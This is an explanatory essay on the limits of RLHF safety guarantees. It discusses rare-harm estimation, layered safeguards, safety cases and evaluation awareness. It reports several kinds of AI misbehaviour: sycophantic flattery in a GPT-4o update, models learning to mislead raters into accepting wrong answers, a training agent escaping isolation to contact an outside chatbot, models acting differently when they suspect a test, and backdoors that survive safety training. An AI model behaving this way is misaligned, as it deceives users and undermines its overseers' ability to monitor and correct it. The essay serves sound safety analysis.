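They also show how easily small tests miss rare harms. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without tricks to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its occasional mistakes could account for some of these cases because it judged so many answers.

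Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by making harmful answers more common on purpose. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$ from it, and estimate the original model's harm rate as

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. Each counts for 0.001, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would most likely contain no harmful ones.

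This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. It could make human ratings of rare harms much more affordable. But it produces an estimate, not a proved upper bound, and if the unsafe version hardly ever gives a particular kind of harmful answer, a limited sample will probably miss it. Each estimate also applies to only one request, and harmless rewording could change a request's harm rate by several orders of magnitude.

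Researchers have to extrapolate to predict harm on untested requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest harm rates. A test of 100 requests roughly shows the worst one in 100, but a service with a million users will receive much more extreme ones. The paper therefore studies how the highest rates grow as the number of requests increases. Angell and colleagues found that a similar approach accurately predicted both average and worst-case harm on unseen requests. Unlike conformal methods, these forecasts have to assume that the extreme cases continue the pattern of the tested ones.

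## How much does the missing guarantee matter in practice?

In April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They used it even though there was no proven bound on how often its answers would be wrong or harmful.

RLHF accounts for part of the appeal of models like InstructGPT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, and on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. RLHF doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone made up information even less often. But labellers preferred the RLHF version overall, and RLHF is designed to produce outputs that people prefer.

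Christiano, who led the 2017 work on Atari games and robots, has defended RLHF as a basic solution on which harder work could build. On that view, the missing guarantee is unsurprising. Many useful technologies also lack a full theory. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it worked.

Regulators approve drugs that nobody fully understands, but they ask for trials that measure a specific outcome in a specific group of patients, with a margin of error. The same standard would allow people to use reward models without a complete theory of them, provided they measure the harm.

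Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, accept that preference-based training is good for developing products such as chatbots. They argue that it cannot support safety guarantees, because raters' feedback is incomplete, the reward model may generalise it wrongly, and nobody can collect examples of every harmful capability. Whether the missing guarantee matters depends on what has gone wrong in practice and whether a guarantee would have helped.

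### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic (too eager to please). The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on such things as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that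 together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

This can happen even if the main signal gets no worse. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up/down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The order changes at a weight of about 43%, above which training pushes the policy toward flattery. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

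The tests before launch gave little warning. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company decided to launch the model based on the positive results, despite the testers' hunches.

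The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could stop the harm without refitting anything because it still had the old model. It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behaviour problems can now block a launch even when user trials look good.

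A guarantee about human approval would not have prevented this. The users who tried the model liked it, so a bound on how often users approved of its answers would probably have supported the launch. A bound on sycophancy might have stopped it, but only if someone had first decided to have people rate answers for sycophancy, and those ratings would have been enough without a bound. For example, if raters had found flattery in 10% of 1,000 answers from the old model and 30% of 1,000 from the new one, the margins of error would have been about 2 and 3 points, much smaller than the 20-point difference.

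The evidence points to OpenAI's choice and weighting of reward signals, followed by its decision to launch despite the testers' doubts. Pretraining is an unlikely cause, since OpenAI's updates consist mainly of new post-training and going back to the previous version removed the problem. It is unclear how much RLHF contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and describes no experiment that removed them one at a time. It says only that the changes "may have played a part". The thumbs ratings also differ from the paired comparisons of classic RLHF, because they come from users rating their own conversations.

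### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers had described the problem well before that update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested. They also found that people's recorded choices tended to favour answers that matched the user's views.

In a test on common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with a good explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Claude 2 and its reward model are long out of date, and the result mainly shows that a reward signal can score agreement above truth.

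When Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy increased, but the model was already sycophantic at the start. The increase therefore doesn't show that RLHF created the habit, and pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the existing evidence as mostly observational and argues that earlier work often left unclear whether the increase came from the learned reward, the training algorithm or the two together.

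*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises a mechanism by which RLHF makes a model endorse the user's view more often. This happens if, among the starting model's answers, those that endorse the user's view already tend to earn higher rewards. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy shows the size of the effect. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than disagreeing. The share of agreeing answers rises to 41% at a KL weight of 1 and to 76% at a weight of 0.25. If agreeing instead earned 0.5 less, the share would fall to about 5% at a weight of 0.25.

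RLHF can reduce sycophancy as readily as increase it, depending on what the reward favours. Sycophancy therefore seems to come from the labels and the starting model's tendency to agree, rather than from the algorithm itself.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because choosing the better of two answers loses too much of what people value. The argument is convincing if developers only collect more labels of the same kind, but they can also check the facts before people compare the answers, or add examples in which the right answer contradicts the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* lists several earlier attempts to reduce sycophancy with synthetic training examples and targeted fine-tuning.

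*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) suggests another possible cause. Raters may mark an answer down because it is wrong or because it makes them uncomfortable, and a single score doesn't show which. A developer could test this cheaply by asking raters for their reason and training on the two kinds of complaint separately.

### Models that learn to convince their raters

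In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF, which provides stronger evidence against RLHF itself. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, then checked those judgments against known solutions. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

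People rewarded answers that looked right, and the models learned more ways to make answers look right, though nobody had set out to train them to deceive. A technique that can detect deliberately planted deception did not work on this unintended deception.

Pretraining can't explain the change, since the models had the same pretraining before and after. The choice of raters and the time limit may explain some of its size, as people with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. Still, we can attribute this failure to RLHF more firmly than the other two. It also makes a guarantee harder to add later, because a cut-off based on ratings from such raters would count convincing mistakes as good answers.

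### Layers in place of a proof

Developers don't claim that training alone makes their models safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four layers of protection. The company trains the model to behave as intended, restricts the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the model does so that people can step in. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert people to it.

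OpenAI changes its mix of safeguards as more people gain access to a model. During training, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment. Once staff use the model for real work, it needs access to the internet and the company's code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, filters and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also reviews past usage for signs of abuse. Before each expansion of access, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards.

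On 20 September, an agent in training used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Isolation, the first layer of protection, had failed. Monitoring, the second, detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

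The safety gained from layering safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with a simple calculation. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%.

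Even a small overlap between failures greatly raises the combined failure rate. Suppose each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but all ten fail together in 1% of situations. The combined failure rate is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if the failures were independent. A developer who wants to claim a tiny failure rate therefore has to know about the rare situations in which every safeguard fails, and these are the hardest to study.

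Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. They judge RLHF vulnerable to five:

- AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early on to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
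- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, have all five weaknesses and add a sixth, the risk that AI systems collude. Replacing human raters with an AI judge, or adding one alongside them, therefore gives little protection against the conditions under which RLHF fails.

Methods with different weaknesses exist, but they cost more or remain unproven. Dung and Mai find that two of them, debate and representation engineering, complement each other well. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, though it is not yet known whether this would work in practice. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly.

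These judgements come from reasoning about each method, not from measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They cite one experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training together didn't remove it. This shows that the methods can fail together, though in a model built to have the fault.

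Dung and Mai also left out of their comparison monitoring and other controls on a finished system, though they consider these promising because they differ from training methods. OpenAI's layers include several such controls. A locked network connection doesn't depend on whether raters could tell good answers from bad ones, so it probably fails in different situations from RLHF. An AI monitor is less independent if its training taught it the same mistakes as the system it monitors.

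Monitoring is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent misbehaving (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A developer with several imperfect safety layers still has to decide whether they are enough. One way is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal and said that making them as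 rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants is difficult because each advance in AI brings new complexities.

A safety case can cover questions that no sample of rated answers could settle, such as whether a model could hide its abilities, but its conclusions are usually matters of judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the form of a safety case. It concludes that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of the actual training and an alignment assessment. Each line of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

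Several moderately good reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a mistake. If Anthropic's tests had the same blind spot for earlier models as for new ones, its experience with the earlier models would add much less than it seems to. Terms like "moderately good" and "strong" also have no fixed probabilities attached, so nobody can check them against a failure rate as they could a statistical bound.

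### When a model suspects a test

All this evidence depends heavily on tests. Spelda and Stritecky argue that tests can't verify a complex system, because the number of paths through it grows exponentially. A program with 30 independent yes/no choices has over a billion paths. They add that predicting overall reliability from the tested paths requires assumptions about how errors are distributed.

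That second claim is too strong for some purposes. Developers who draw prompts at random from the population they care about can bound the average error rate without knowing how the errors are distributed, as the calibration methods do. But the bound holds only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In its own behavioural audits, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity to see whether this suspicion also affected what the model did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge found that suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with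 32% to 36% for three other Claude models.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

The effect on a statistical bound could be large. A test of 3,000 answers with none harmful would normally support an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of harmful answers. In the worst case, the model suspects a test 96% of the time and gives no harmful answers when it does. Only 120 of the answers then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the bound for that behaviour rises to 2.5%.

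Making the test resemble real use, or rating a random sample of real conversations, is more efficient than adding test prompts of the same kind. OpenAI already replays records of its staff's coding sessions to see how a new model tends to behave. But real conversations can only be rated after people have received the answers, so those ratings can't show that a first release is safe.

### Where a bound would change a decision

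An upper bound on the error rate is most useful when the work is repetitive, requests arrive steadily and some errors are tolerable. Suppose a company pays $2 to have a person check each customer-service answer, and an unchecked error costs $50. Dropping the checks saves money if fewer than 4% of answers contain an error. In a sample of 100 answers, raters find 3 errors. The estimated error rate of 3% is below 4%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 7.6%, so the company should keep the checks for now. If raters instead find 90 errors in a sample of 3,000, the estimate is the same but the upper bound is 3.5%, so the company can drop the checks. A hospital could use the same method to decide how many machine-written X-ray reports to send out unread.

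A guaranteed error rate would change little for someone who wants ideas for a birthday speech, because they read every suggestion and throw away the bad ones. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot can usually rely on an ordinary comparison, as long as it measures the right things. With the GPT-4o update, a sycophancy score with a limit agreed in advance would have given the doubtful testers a measurement to weigh against the good numbers.

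Bounds from ordinary ratings also help little when the main danger is a determined attacker or a single catastrophic act. Spelda and Stritecky cite a finding that fewer than 100 training examples can undo a model's safety training, so a certificate for an open model stops applying as soon as someone fine-tunes it. If an agent could destroy a company's records, even one failure in a million actions might be too many. Few companies could afford enough ratings to show a rate that low, and the company would do better to keep backups that the agent can't reach.
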